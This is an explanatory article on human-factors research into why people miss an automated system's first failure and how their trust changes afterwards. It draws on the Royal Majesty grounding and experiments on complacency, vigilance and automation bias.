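# The first failure of an automated system: why users miss it and how their trust should adjust

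## What a first failure is

A first failure is the first error that an automated system makes in a given user's experience after a run of correct performance, whether or not the user notices it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, are interested in first failures because people who supervise a dependable system often miss its first error, and may trust the system less from then on if they catch it. Most of the experiments come from aviation, process control and driving, and since 2025 some have involved people who hand work to AI agents.

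### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the voyage. Less than an hour after the ship left port, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate at its connection, and by 13:12 the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, using the ship's heading and speed to estimate how far it had moved from the last known position.

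This kind of dead reckoning doesn't account for sideways drift. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track by about half a nautical mile an hour, according to Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB, the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage, though the time from the first loss of signal was about 33 and a half hours.

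The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's. Its small screen then showed SOL and DR, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The officers went to it every hour to copy the position onto the chart. They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

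Most of the checks the officers made could not have exposed the error, because they relied on the same GPS receiver. The hourly fixes on the chart were GPS positions, so they fell along the planned track. The radar map also took its position from the GPS. The autopilot's alarm for bad position data sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

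The ship also had Loran-C, an independent navigation instrument that used radio signals from stations on land. It showed the ship's true position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer did not consult it because he considered it a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. According to Degani, the ship was then about 14 miles off its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking.

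The GPS had failed before, for a few minutes at a time, when the signal faltered and the radar map jumped about. The crew called this "chopping", and it usually set off the position alarm. The June 1995 failure was new in that it was long and set off no alarm. The earlier episodes had probably made it harder to spot, since the officers had learned from them to expect GPS trouble to be loud and visible. The NTSB suggested that the officers had come to depend on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and had stopped reading the status letters on the receiver. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this habit in 1980 and called it primary/backup inversion.

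### Reliability, trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (2004), a widely cited review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) adopts a definition by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which covers any device or system that does something a person used to do or conceivably could do. The second definition is useful here because it implies that a person could in principle do the job and therefore check it.

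Whether an automated system has failed depends on the job it is there to do. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver was programmed to mark its data as invalid whenever it lost the satellites. The autopilot was not programmed to read that mark, because its makers expected a receiver without satellites to send blank data or stop sending. Apart from the cable, each device did what its designers intended, but the ship was still in the wrong place. The NTSB called this a "silent" failure mode. A silent failure is one that the system does not announce. The receiver did chirp, but for one second and in another part of the bridge, which is nearly the same as no announcement.

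Reliability is the proportion of occasions on which a system performs correctly. A diagnostic aid that gets 20 faults right and then one wrong has a reliability of 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A user who has seen only the first 20 has seen a reliability of 100 per cent, and cannot tell from that record that the aid is imperfect. Reliability also depends on the period measured. The ship's GPS had been highly reliable over about three years, but it was wrong for nearly all of this voyage.

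Trust is the user's attitude that the system will do its job. Lee and See add that the term applies only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking for a rating. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act, or accepting its output, with little or no checking. Lee and See use a framework from social psychology to distinguish the two. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation completely and still do the job by hand, because there is no time to switch the automation on or because doing so is not worth the effort.

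Trust can also recover after a first failure while users continue to check the automation more closely. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this in *Misuse of automation* (2010), where engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could open the raw readings to check it. For one group the aid's first diagnosis was wrong and the next 20 were right. This group's trust ratings dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92.0 per cent in a group whose aid had made no error so far, and the gap lasted the whole session. The difference is modest, partly because the experimenters had told everybody to cross-check and nearly everybody did. Still, anyone who inferred the students' reliance from their trust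 ratings at the end would have been wrong.

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how well trust separates different levels of capability. Resolution is poor if a system gets much worse and the user's trust barely changes. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than the whole system. The trust of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers lacked specificity. Their high opinion of the GPS was about right for the GPS in general but quite wrong for a GPS in dead-reckoning mode, and they did not know which mode it was in. Trust therefore has to be calibrated in particular situations as well as on average.

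### Occurring, being noticed, being understood

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, describe how people manage automation errors by detecting, understanding and correcting them. Any of these steps may come long after the error, or never. Discussions of "the first failure" often don't distinguish between the first failure that occurs, the first that the user notices and the first that the user understands, though on the *Royal Majesty* these were far apart in time.

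The failure occurred on the first afternoon, and evidence of it began to accumulate on the second evening. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west, and he never confirmed it by eye. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights that a ship in the traffic lanes would not normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also failed to find the next buoy, and told the master he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy.

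So he had noticed something odd but had blamed the wrong instrument. When the ship veered sharply at about 22:20, he took over the steering by hand without knowing why it had veered. The master had the GPS and the Loran-C checked only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS position was off by at least 15 miles. Investigators later found the reasons for the error, including the cable and the "invalid" mark that the autopilot never read.

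Users can adjust their trust only after they notice a failure, because trust rests on beliefs, and beliefs come from the information a person has. A user who doesn't notice a failure counts it as another occasion on which the system worked, which seems to give them more reason to trust it. Every hour the officers plotted a fix that lay on the track, so their grounds for trusting the GPS seemed to grow while its performance got steadily worse.

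A user's first failure is the first time they believe the system has erred, however they came to believe it. A colleague's warning can lower trust in a system that has never failed in the user's own hands. A user who wrongly thinks that a correct system has made an error will also trust it less. So an experimenter who plants an error and then averages everyone's trust ratings is mixing people who have had a reason to trust the system less with people who have not.

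A user's understanding of a failure affects which part of their trust changes. When the officers noticed chopping, for example, they worked out by trial and error that they should switch the autopilot to a different steering mode before acknowledging the alarm, or the autopilot would accept the bad position data. They still trusted the GPS at other times. This adjustment was sensible and specific but incomplete, because they had learned to deal with one kind of signal loss without learning that there could be another.

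### Two meanings of "first-failure effect"

The phrase "first-failure effect" has two meanings in the literature. One is that people handle the first failure worse than later ones, missing it more often, responding more slowly or recovering less well. Researchers usually trace this meaning to work that Merlo, Wickens and Yeh published in 2000. The other is the claim that trust drops further after the first failure than after later ones.

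Later authors tend to support the trust claim by citing *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* (Wickens and Xu, 2002), a review of experiments on imperfect automation. Its abstract separates the negative effects of the first failure from those of later ones, but it does not mention a drop in trust, and the effects it describes occur when the automation fails. This is closer to the performance meaning, so a citation of the review does not by itself show which effect an author means.

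Evidence for one of the two claims is not evidence for the other. A person who misses the first failure altogether has handled it as badly as possible but has no reason to trust the system less. Another person may catch it at once and deal with it perfectly, yet lose a lot of trust. Reichenbach and colleagues reported a pattern that fits the claim about trust, in which students' ratings fell again after a second failure but by less than after the first. The smaller fall is hard to interpret, though, because the students' trust was already lower before the second failure.

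### The vigilance decrement and the cry-wolf effect

First failures are easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. Psychologists have studied it since Norman Mackworth's experiments on radar watch-keeping in the 1940s. The decrement depends on how long a person has been watching, so a rested replacement should restore performance. The difficulty of catching a first failure depends on the system's record, which does not reset when the watch changes. On the *Royal Majesty*, a new officer took over every four hours and none of them caught the error. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped before this one, and the lookouts' first reports reached him about half an hour after he came on duty. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. The two problems can occur together, and they are hard to tell apart in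 an experiment that places its only failure at the end of a long session.

The cry-wolf effect is the habit of ignoring a system that has raised too many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain how designers cause it. A low alarm threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. Designers tend to set the threshold low because they assume that a missed event is worse than a false alarm, and they do not always realise that operators may respond by ignoring correct alarms too.

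Before the first failure, a user has seen no errors and may trust the system too much, unlike a user who has seen it fail many times and trusts it too little. A false alarm can be a first failure, but it is unusually easy to notice because the alarm draws the user's attention. When an alarm fails to sound during a real emergency, the user has to find the error some other way.

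## Missing a failure while busy with other work

People who supervise a machine have to check it from time to time to find errors that don't trigger an alarm, but most of them have other work that competes with checking. When they miss a failure, investigators and researchers often attribute the miss to complacency.

The word "complacency" used to describe a state of mind. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from American pilots and controllers, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified belief that the system is in order. Gawron's 2019 research review, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, begins from this definition. But nobody can see self-satisfaction, and an investigator who knows that a pilot missed something can always suppose that the pilot was self-satisfied. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human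 Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey defined complacency by behaviour. Under their definition, a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

Suppose a plant's rules require an operator to read a gauge every minute, and the operator reads it every five. Under the 2010 definition, that is complacency only if the operator then misses a fault or catches it late. An operator who reads the gauge every minute and still fails to see that it is wrong has made a different kind of error. Setting the standard is the hardest part, because researchers disagree about how often a sensible person would check a system that hardly ever fails. The definition also doesn't mention trust, so experiments have to settle whether too much trust causes complacency.

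### Three tasks at once

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people performed three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. They steered a drifting marker back onto its target, managed the aircraft's fuel, and watched the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated routine detected and dealt with the malfunctions, so participants had to step in only when it missed one.

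For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at about 88 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others it switched between a high and a low level every ten minutes. People with constant reliability detected 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while people with varying reliability detected 82 per cent. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. A plausible reason is that the switching kept people wary, because they regularly saw the routine perform badly.

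The researchers also removed the steering and fuel tasks, so participants had only the gauges to watch. Participants then detected nearly every failure, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied.

In a comparison that Parasuraman and other colleagues summarised in a 1996 chapter, people who monitored the engines by hand while also handling the steering and fuel detected 70 per cent of the malfunctions. People who supervised an automated routine while doing the same two other tasks detected fewer than 40 per cent. Pilots did somewhat better than that, but still detected fewer than 60 per cent. These figures come from *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a companion review on how people detect failures.

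People missed some malfunctions when they had only a heavy workload, and almost none when they had only automation. They missed most malfunctions only when they had both. This makes sense if people who are short of time spend less of it on whichever task seems to be getting done without them.

In all of these experiments, the automation failed by doing nothing when it should have acted, and the participants made errors of omission. Following a wrong recommendation is a different error, which people can make even while looking directly at the advice.

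### A single failure

The 1993 experiment is limited as evidence about first failures because participants met failure after failure, so hardly any of the ones they missed were first failures. They also had every chance to learn that the routine made mistakes. At 88 per cent reliability, it missed about one malfunction in eight, and nobody would keep an engine warning system that poor in a cockpit. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS, by contrast, had worked well for about three years before its long failure. People who miss two thirds of the failures of a routine that visibly makes mistakes will probably do no better with one they have never seen fail, but the experiment didn't test this.

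In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor automation that failed once in a 30-minute session, early for some and late for others. The work differed in complexity across three groups, one of which did the full flight simulation with its several tasks. People who also had other flight tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored. More people also missed a late failure than an early one. Participants had seen a longer run of correct performance by then, but they had also been watching for longer, so the vigilance decrement could account for the difference.

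*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several cockpit displays for failures. Reliability closer to that of real equipment severely impaired monitoring, which also got worse as people gained experience with the system. If people could rest between sessions, fatigue is a poor explanation for a decline that continued from one session to the next. People also monitored worse when the displays took more thought to interpret. In the dissertation behind the article, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the decline with experience continued on the more demanding monitoring tasks. This is worrying for designers because organisations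 most want to automate complex and highly reliable systems.

Most of these participants were students, but Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers. In a simulation of a planned system in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions, a computer aid helped the controllers spot conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and found the work less demanding. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without any aid. Eye-movement records may help explain why, since controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

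The aid is still a reasonable idea despite both results, because it helped with the ordinary work, which is nearly all of the work, and performance suffered on the rare occasion when it was wrong. But experience did not protect the controllers on that occasion. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

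### An aid that did little harm

Before the 1993 experiment, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had forty students monitor a mock radar console for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and each aircraft was labeled with its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see. It was harder to notice two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude, because students had to compare the numbers. An event that nobody noticed disappeared after 90 seconds.

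Half the students had a computer aid that displayed a message whenever it detected two aircraft at the same altitude. The aid missed two real conflicts, one about midway through the first half-hour and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The 20 students with the aid had 40 chances in total to catch these conflicts, and they caught 35. The 20 students without it caught 36 of 40. Students in both groups missed only the conflict in the last half-hour, so all 20 students with the aid caught its first failure.

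They were slow to do so, however. On average they took 28.2 seconds to detect the first conflict that the aid missed, against 14.1 seconds for the students who had been searching for themselves all along. Some of the aided students took much longer than the rest. For the second missed conflict the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the aided students had barely improved. The gap closed because the unaided students had slowed by nearly ten seconds over the two hours, as people usually do on this task. The experiment therefore gives some support to the worry about first failures, although researchers usually cite it as the contrary result.

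Thackray and Touchstone attributed their result mainly to their instructions. They had told the students that the aid would probably miss a few conflicts and that acting as its backup was an important part of the job. In their experience students took these simulations seriously, and the two groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly afterwards. They also thought that two hours might be too short for complacency to develop, and suggested long field studies with rare failures. Reichenbach and colleagues' life-support experiment supports their explanation about the effect of instructions, since nearly all its participants cross-checked the aid after the experimenters told them to.

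The 1993 experiment suggests another explanation. The students at the radar console had no steering or fuel to attend to. They watched a single screen, and the Xs they were also looking for appeared in the same blocks of text as the altitudes, so a student scanning for Xs was already reading the right part of the display. Both groups kept finding the Xs quickly for the full two hours. Parasuraman and colleagues found almost no missed failures when monitoring was the only task, so it's not surprising that Thackray and Touchstone found few. Every student with the aid received the instructions and had no other work, so Thackray and Touchstone's experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the good performance.

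### What kind of work competes

Experiments on competing work are older than the idea of complacency. In the 1970s engineers tested whether a pilot notices a fault sooner when flying the aircraft or when watching an autopilot fly it, and they got opposite answers. Gawron compares the studies. In 1977 Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator with no visibility. The pilots missed failures only on an axis of motion they were controlling by hand, never on one the autopilot controlled. In experiments at the University of Illinois from 1978, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens had people follow a moving target on a screen. Participants were faster and more accurate at noticing a change in how the controls behaved when they did the steering themselves.

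William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right, because steering helps a person detect a fault only if it provides clues to the fault and leaves enough attention to use them. Otherwise it adds to the workload. People following a target on a screen had plenty of clues and little else to do, whereas landing blind in gusting wind takes most of a pilot's attention. Rouse's explanation was a conjecture, but it fits the later flight simulations, in which the steering and fuel tasks gave no clues about the engine gauges.

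In 1980, Wickens and Kessel then tested which kinds of extra work interfered with detecting faults. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting faults in a system they were watching, but a second steering task did not. For people who were steering by hand, the second steering task interfered and the arithmetic did not. Wickens and Kessel concluded that watching a system draws on perception and thought, which arithmetic also uses, while steering draws more on the capacity to respond. This matters for people supervising automation because mental arithmetic made people miss faults even though it did not require them to look away.

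Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, under high and low workload. Participants detected fewer automation failures when the workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses, when it failed to flag an event, about two and a half times as often as they overlooked its false alarms.

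### Looking away

The simplest explanation for a missed failure is that the person was looking somewhere else, and the air traffic controllers' eye movements seem to support this. The same explanation seemed plausible for the early flight simulations, because the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle. Perhaps participants would have caught the failures if the gauges had been in front of them.

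Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and people still monitored it poorly when its reliability was constant. In the same year, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues put the automated display where participants were already looking to do their manual work, and participants still missed failures.

These experiments are compatible with the finding about the controllers. A person who never looks at a display will not see a failure on it, so it is natural that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. But people can also look at a display and still miss a failure. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people absorbed in one task fail to see something in plain view, and the later flight simulations look like examples of it. The eye tracking by Foroughi and colleagues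 is consistent with this, since their participants divided their looking fairly evenly among the automated displays throughout the experiment and still missed many failures.

Attention can also leave the display when there is no other work to do. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, studied this in 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, who supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles. About every two minutes they were asked what they had just been thinking about. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the task in 30 per cent of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47 per cent in the last ten. At those moments they rated the work as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, which the researchers took as a sign that they were less engaged. The researchers measured pupils only while a person was looking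 at the main screen, so these people were thinking about something else while their eyes were on the autopilot. Smaller pupils are only indirect evidence, however, that they would have missed an error.

The experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Duley and colleagues suggest that looking away is only part of why users miss failures. If so, better placement of displays would not be enough to solve the problem, and an eye tracker would not be enough for an employer to check for complacency.

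### Trusting too much

The other popular explanation is over-trust, in which people stop checking a system because it has worked so well that they expect it to keep working. Some evidence supports this. Bailey and Scerbo found that raising the automation's reliability increased people's trust and worsened their monitoring. In Bailey's dissertation, people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more often, monitored worse overall.

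But reliability changed both trust and monitoring in these studies, so the two could be correlated even if neither affects the other. People have good reason to trust a highly reliable system, but its failures are also rare, and people are poor at finding rare things however much they trust the system. Comparing more and less trusting people only partly solves this problem, because the two groups may differ in other ways too. The dissertation and the article also seem to describe the same pair of studies, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

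Other research looks at personality. In the early 1990s, Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure how prone a person is to complacency. It has 20 statements about automation in general, such as one about whether cash machines save people time compared with a bank teller. Gawron describes a 2001 study in which Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues used it with 40 students, who had the familiar task of monitoring an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. The half with higher complacency scores did worse at monitoring, as the over-trust explanation predicts.

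The high scorers were also worse at steering, which they did without automation. Complacency scores correlated strongly with scores on a second questionnaire, which asks how often people fail to notice signposts and make similar slips in daily life (0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match), and with proneness to boredom (0.60). So the complacency questionnaire may largely pick out absent-minded people, who would do worse at almost any task that needs sustained attention. Prinzel and colleagues concluded only that personality has something to do with who becomes complacent, and their results support little more than that.

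Several other findings are hard to square with over-trust as the main cause. In the 1993 experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability monitored it badly. For some of them it missed more than 40 per cent of malfunctions, so it is hard to believe that they thought highly of it. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly everything, though their automation was also imperfect. Foroughi and colleagues gave each display a different reliability, of 70, 85 or 95 per cent, and detection hardly differed between them. People also looked at the displays about equally, and the researchers took both results as a sign that people trusted the set as a whole instead of judging each display separately. That trust would be poorly calibrated because it lacked specificity, but it would not mean that anybody trusted the whole set too much.

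The French drone experiment tested a similar idea directly. Gouraud and colleagues expected a more reliable autopilot to make people complacent, so that their minds wandered more. Each of the 16 volunteers supervised the autopilot on two days. It chose the wrong side in 40 per cent of its manoeuvres on one day and in 7 per cent on the other. The volunteers rightly trusted it less on the day it made more mistakes, but their minds wandered about equally often on both days, and their trust in it was unrelated to whether they were concentrating. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a weak link between trust and attention, but a strong one should have shown up.

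## Accepting the first wrong recommendation

Users of an automated system make an omission error when they fail to act on a problem because the system gave no alert, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an example of each from flying. In the first, a pilot relies on the autopilot while the aircraft slowly drifts off its altitude. No alert sounds and the pilot does nothing, although the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan. The second comes from an experiment that Mosier, Palmer and Degani published in 1992, in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An electronic checklist advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent of the pilots who had this checklist shut it down, against 25 per cent of those who had a paper one.

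People often accept wrong advice the first time an automated system gives it, and some do so after opening the readings that contradict it. This happens even though wrong advice should be easier to catch than a silent failure. Advice arrives at a definite moment, so the user knows when to check it and usually what to check it against. To notice a silent failure, a person has to look at the right instrument at the right time without any prompt.

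### Pilots and a false fire warning

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this automation bias, the use of a machine's cue as a shortcut in place of a careful search for information. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested it on airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the set-up. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five indications besides the message on the alerting display. During the flight, that display announced a fire that did not exist.

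Every pilot shut down an engine (Aviation Today reports "virtually all"). On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that a fire message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. When they described their decision, 67 per cent remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there. The pilots also made omission errors 55 per cent of the time when the automation failed without an alert.

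The pilots probably weren't just being cautious when they shut down an engine on a false alarm. A real fire would be much worse than losing one engine, but they said they thought shutting it down was the riskier choice, and they did it anyway. The false memories also suggest that many of them believed they had checked.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had tried to make them feel that way, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

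All the pilots had the automation, so we can't tell how many of the omissions they would have made without it. Each pilot also encountered several automation problems during the session, so the false fire may not have been the first failure.

### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, added the missing comparison between people working with and without an automated aid. They had 80 students work through a simple flight simulation with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marked point on the map. Students had to press a particular button for each event. Half had only their instruments, while the other half also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable and that the instruments were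 always right.

Skitka reports in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, that students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it stayed silent, or 41 per cent. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The unaided students received no instructions, so the experiment has no comparison for these commission errors.

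Skitka and colleagues' summary that people without the aid outperformed people with it is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, because the unaided students got many of the ordinary events wrong. But a student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88, so the students with the aid averaged less than one correct response more than that, even though they also had instruments that were never wrong.

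Overtrust doesn't explain this very well. The aid's instructions were right 94 per cent of the time, but the students guessed about 82 per cent, so they were following advice from a system they underrated. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44). Distrust may have protected them, but a student who catches more wrong instructions will also remember more of them. Commission errors correlated more strongly with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66). Skitka compares this to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

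Skitka and colleagues counted students' responses to the six wrong instructions together, so their averages don't separate responses to the first from responses to the sixth.

### The Berlin life-support simulation

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology isolated the first wrong recommendation. They used a simulation of the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which Reichenbach and colleagues also used to measure how trust recovers. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range, and normally runs on its own. When one of nine possible faults occurs, such as a leaking or blocked valve, an alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out the cause and send the right repair order. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order was wrong,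 the alarm stays red. Throughout, the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that pops up about twice a minute.

An aid can supply the diagnosis. To check it, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, and the reading stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to check, and the hardest also required the operator to intervene in the system and watch the effect. The computer logged every click, so the researchers could tell whether a person had opened enough information to find a given diagnosis wrong. Skitka and colleagues could not do this, because their gauges were always on the screen and looking at one left no record.

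*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments, the first of which the researchers appear to have presented in 2008. In that experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on the faults and how to deal with them. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and 42 worked with one of three versions of it. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before sending a repair order. Over two hours the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, and then it misdiagnosed the next one.

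Eighteen of the 42 students, or 43 per cent, accepted the first wrong recommendation. The fault was not hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid did so correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed, as one would expect of people who had stopped checking. The other 11 followed the aid even though they had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong.

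The share of participants who follow a wrong diagnosis varies between experiments. It was 43 per cent in this one, but 21 and 75 per cent in two other experiments that the Berlin group published in 2008. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully, and people whose training had never included a failure of the aid were the most likely to skip the checks.

### Three routes to the same error

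These students could have reached the wrong repair order in three ways. They could have accepted the diagnosis without opening the readings that would refute it, opened the readings without taking them in, or seen the contradiction and decided to believe the aid. The difference matters because an employer who makes staff open every reading will help only the people who would otherwise have left them closed.

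The click log shows which students did not check. One reason seems to be the effort involved. While the aid was working properly, students opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults. For the most complex faults, which also required interventions, they completed 91.1 per cent of the necessary steps. The drop is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if people save effort by skipping checks that have always given the same result.

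It is harder to show that users look at information without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues first found signs of this in the time that students spent on each reading. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it spent the same time per reading as when the aid was right. If they had noticed that a gauge contradicted the diagnosis and had to choose between them, they should have taken at least a little longer. The researchers thought that the students who accepted the diagnosis had kept clicking through the checks without paying attention, much like the people in the flight simulations who missed failures on a display in front of them.

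The second experiment, whose trust ratings Reichenbach and colleagues had reported in 2010, tested this more directly with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to each other. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, nine of them at the aid's first error. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed to check the diagnosis. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

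Faulty memory, rather than inattention, might explain this result. The questions came after the decision, and a student who had just accepted a diagnosis might recall the readings as fitting it, as the pilots recalled signs of fire that were absent. But 73 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could report the necessary readings, so the questions were not too hard. The timing evidence from the first experiment also points to inattention, and it doesn't depend on memory. Together, the two experiments make a fair case that some people look at contrary evidence without taking it in, though the case is based on 11 students in one experiment and four in the other.

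That leaves discounting, in which a person knows about the contradiction and prefers the machine. Skitka tested for it with written scenarios in which nobody could overlook the evidence. In one, 70 students imagined piloting an aircraft with two engines. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices between the computer and the gauges, whose stated reliabilities varied. Discounting would have made the students lean towards the computer, but on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally went with whichever source was more reliable. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also gave averages close to zero.

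In the car and power plant scenarios, one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Students tended to side with the source that called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the power plant scenario, this tendency was strongest when doing nothing might release radioactivity. The false fire warning also told people to act, as wrong instructions in this kind of experiment usually do. Part of what looks like deference to a machine may therefore be a readiness to act when in doubt.

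Students reading about an emergency on paper, with each instrument's reliability spelled out, are in a very different situation from pilots in a cockpit, and the pilots' questionnaire showed that people don't always do what they say they would. Still, Skitka's scenarios and the Berlin recall questions both suggest that people rarely discount evidence outright, at least when it is clear and they have registered it.

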